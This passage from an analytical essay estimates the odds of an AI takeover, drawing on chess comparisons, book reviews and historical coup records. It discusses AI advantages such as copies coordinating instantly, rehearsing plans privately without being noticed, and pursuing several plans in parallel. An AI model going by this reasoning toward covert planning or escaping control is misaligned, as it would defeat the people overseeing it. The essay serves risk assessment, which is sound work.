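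If this is right, we learn little about an AI's chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of the stages in a published takeover story. A human author thought of those stages, and a more capable planner would choose a better plan. The AI's chance would be at least as high as that of the best plan any human can describe, provided the AI could recognise a better plan.

That proviso matters when the AI has to judge its plans without trying them. Suppose an AI compares ten plans that each have an actual 40% chance of success, and its estimates are typically wrong by about ten percentage points in either direction. The plan it rates highest will seem to have about a 55% chance. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse as the planner considers more options. Chess programs mostly avoid it because the rules let them calculate what each move leads to.

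Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a 2025 review of the book, raises other objections to the comparison. Chess players can see the whole board and know all the rules. They also start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game, whereas an AI trying to take over would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. The reviewer points out that Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing were cleverer than Roosevelt and Churchill and helped them win a war, yet none gained much political power. There is little sign, however, that any of them wanted it.

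*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses chess to estimate how much unequal forces might matter. The chess program AlphaZero is rated about 3,500 and a typical grandmaster about 2,500. A player with a lead of 1,000 rating points is expected to take 99.7% of the points available in their games. Each missing pawn lowers a player's rating by roughly 200 points and a missing queen by about 2,000, so AlphaZero without its queen would play at about 1,500, which is 1,000 points below the grandmaster. The estimate assumes that the effects of missing pieces simply add up, and a program trained to play without a queen would probably do better. Still, a weaker player with a large enough material advantage should win.

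Another difference is that a takeover might be a single game. The abler side could lose it, just as a better poker player can lose a few hands, according to a comment in the LessWrong discussion *When do brains beat brawn in chess*. But the commenter adds that controlling the planet's weather might take fewer resources than predicting it a year ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree, since their claim is about steering events rather than predicting them.

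The review in Understanding AI also finds a tension in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers cannot reliably shape an AI's goals because training resembles evolution, in which "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are". Yet they guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and design new forms of life. The reviewer thinks living things, battles and elections are too complex for any mind to predict fully, so even a superintelligence would need slow experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the engineers' problem is ignorance, which a better mind could overcome. Asking how large *r* is amounts to asking how much of that ignorance a better mind could overcome without experiments.

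The reviewer's last argument is that a person can avoid losing to a chess program by playing the moves that a copy of it recommends. In a takeover attempt, people could likewise ask other AI systems for advice, so the most able AI would have to outwit humans helped by the second most able. Barak and Edelman make the same point. It is probably the best reply to the Stockfish comparison, but it depends on honest advice. The reviewer accepts the book's argument that people can't design AI models that predictably follow instructions, and then relies on models that follow instructions well enough to defend us. That defence requires the helpful systems to be only somewhat reliable, but they must not all fail for the same reason. Nobody knows whether future systems will meet those conditions.

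### Whether the human record applies

The historical cases probably overstate how often an AI would fail in some ways, because the people in them had weaknesses that an AI would not share. Software doesn't get tired. Copies of one AI could exchange messages in a fraction of a second, and they could in principle open their records to each other, which would remove the kind of mistrust that made Beckwith disregard the late report about the hostages. An AI could also rehearse the digital parts of a plan thousands of times on private machines without anyone noticing.

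All four advantages shrink when the plan reaches people, and an AI can't rehearse with hired helpers without telling them something.

An AI could also raise the chance that at least one plan works by trying several in parallel, although *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that listing many routes to success can inflate a probability estimate, just as listing many required stages can shrink it. Replanning partway through would also help, since fast control can make up for poor forecasts. A reader of Understanding AI argued this by quoting the essayist Gwern on how engineers contain unstable plasma in fusion reactors.

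In other ways the record probably understates an AI's risk of failure:

- No one has done it before. As Zweibelson (2023) notes in *The Singleton Paradox*, no person or group in more than 40 centuries has gained lasting control of all humanity. He also suggests that an AI might fight by ideas that no human theory of war contains, which would make the record a poor guide in both directions.
- An AI would need human labour and a great deal of working machinery. One reader of the Understanding AI review wondered whether a superintelligence could do its evil work with existing energy supplies or would have to spend a decade fighting for planning permission to build another 100 gigawatts.
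- The opposition would be worldwide. The CIA usually faced one government at a time, often a weak one, and the rest of the world mostly stayed out of it. An open attempt to rule everyone would give rival governments a reason to cooperate, though they might be slow to do it.
- The goal is lasting control. Suppose the eight-stage plan has its best odds, 92%, and the AI then has a 95% chance of keeping power through each year. Ten years later it would still be in control only 55% of the time. A ruler who grows more secure with time would do better than this, but most of the success rates in the historical record stop counting soon after the takeover.

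The AI's advantages mostly lower the risk at each stage, while the size of the task adds stages, and these effects can almost cancel out. An eight-stage plan with a 10% chance of failure at each stage succeeds 43% of the time, and an 80-stage plan with a 1% chance of failure at each stage succeeds 45% of the time.
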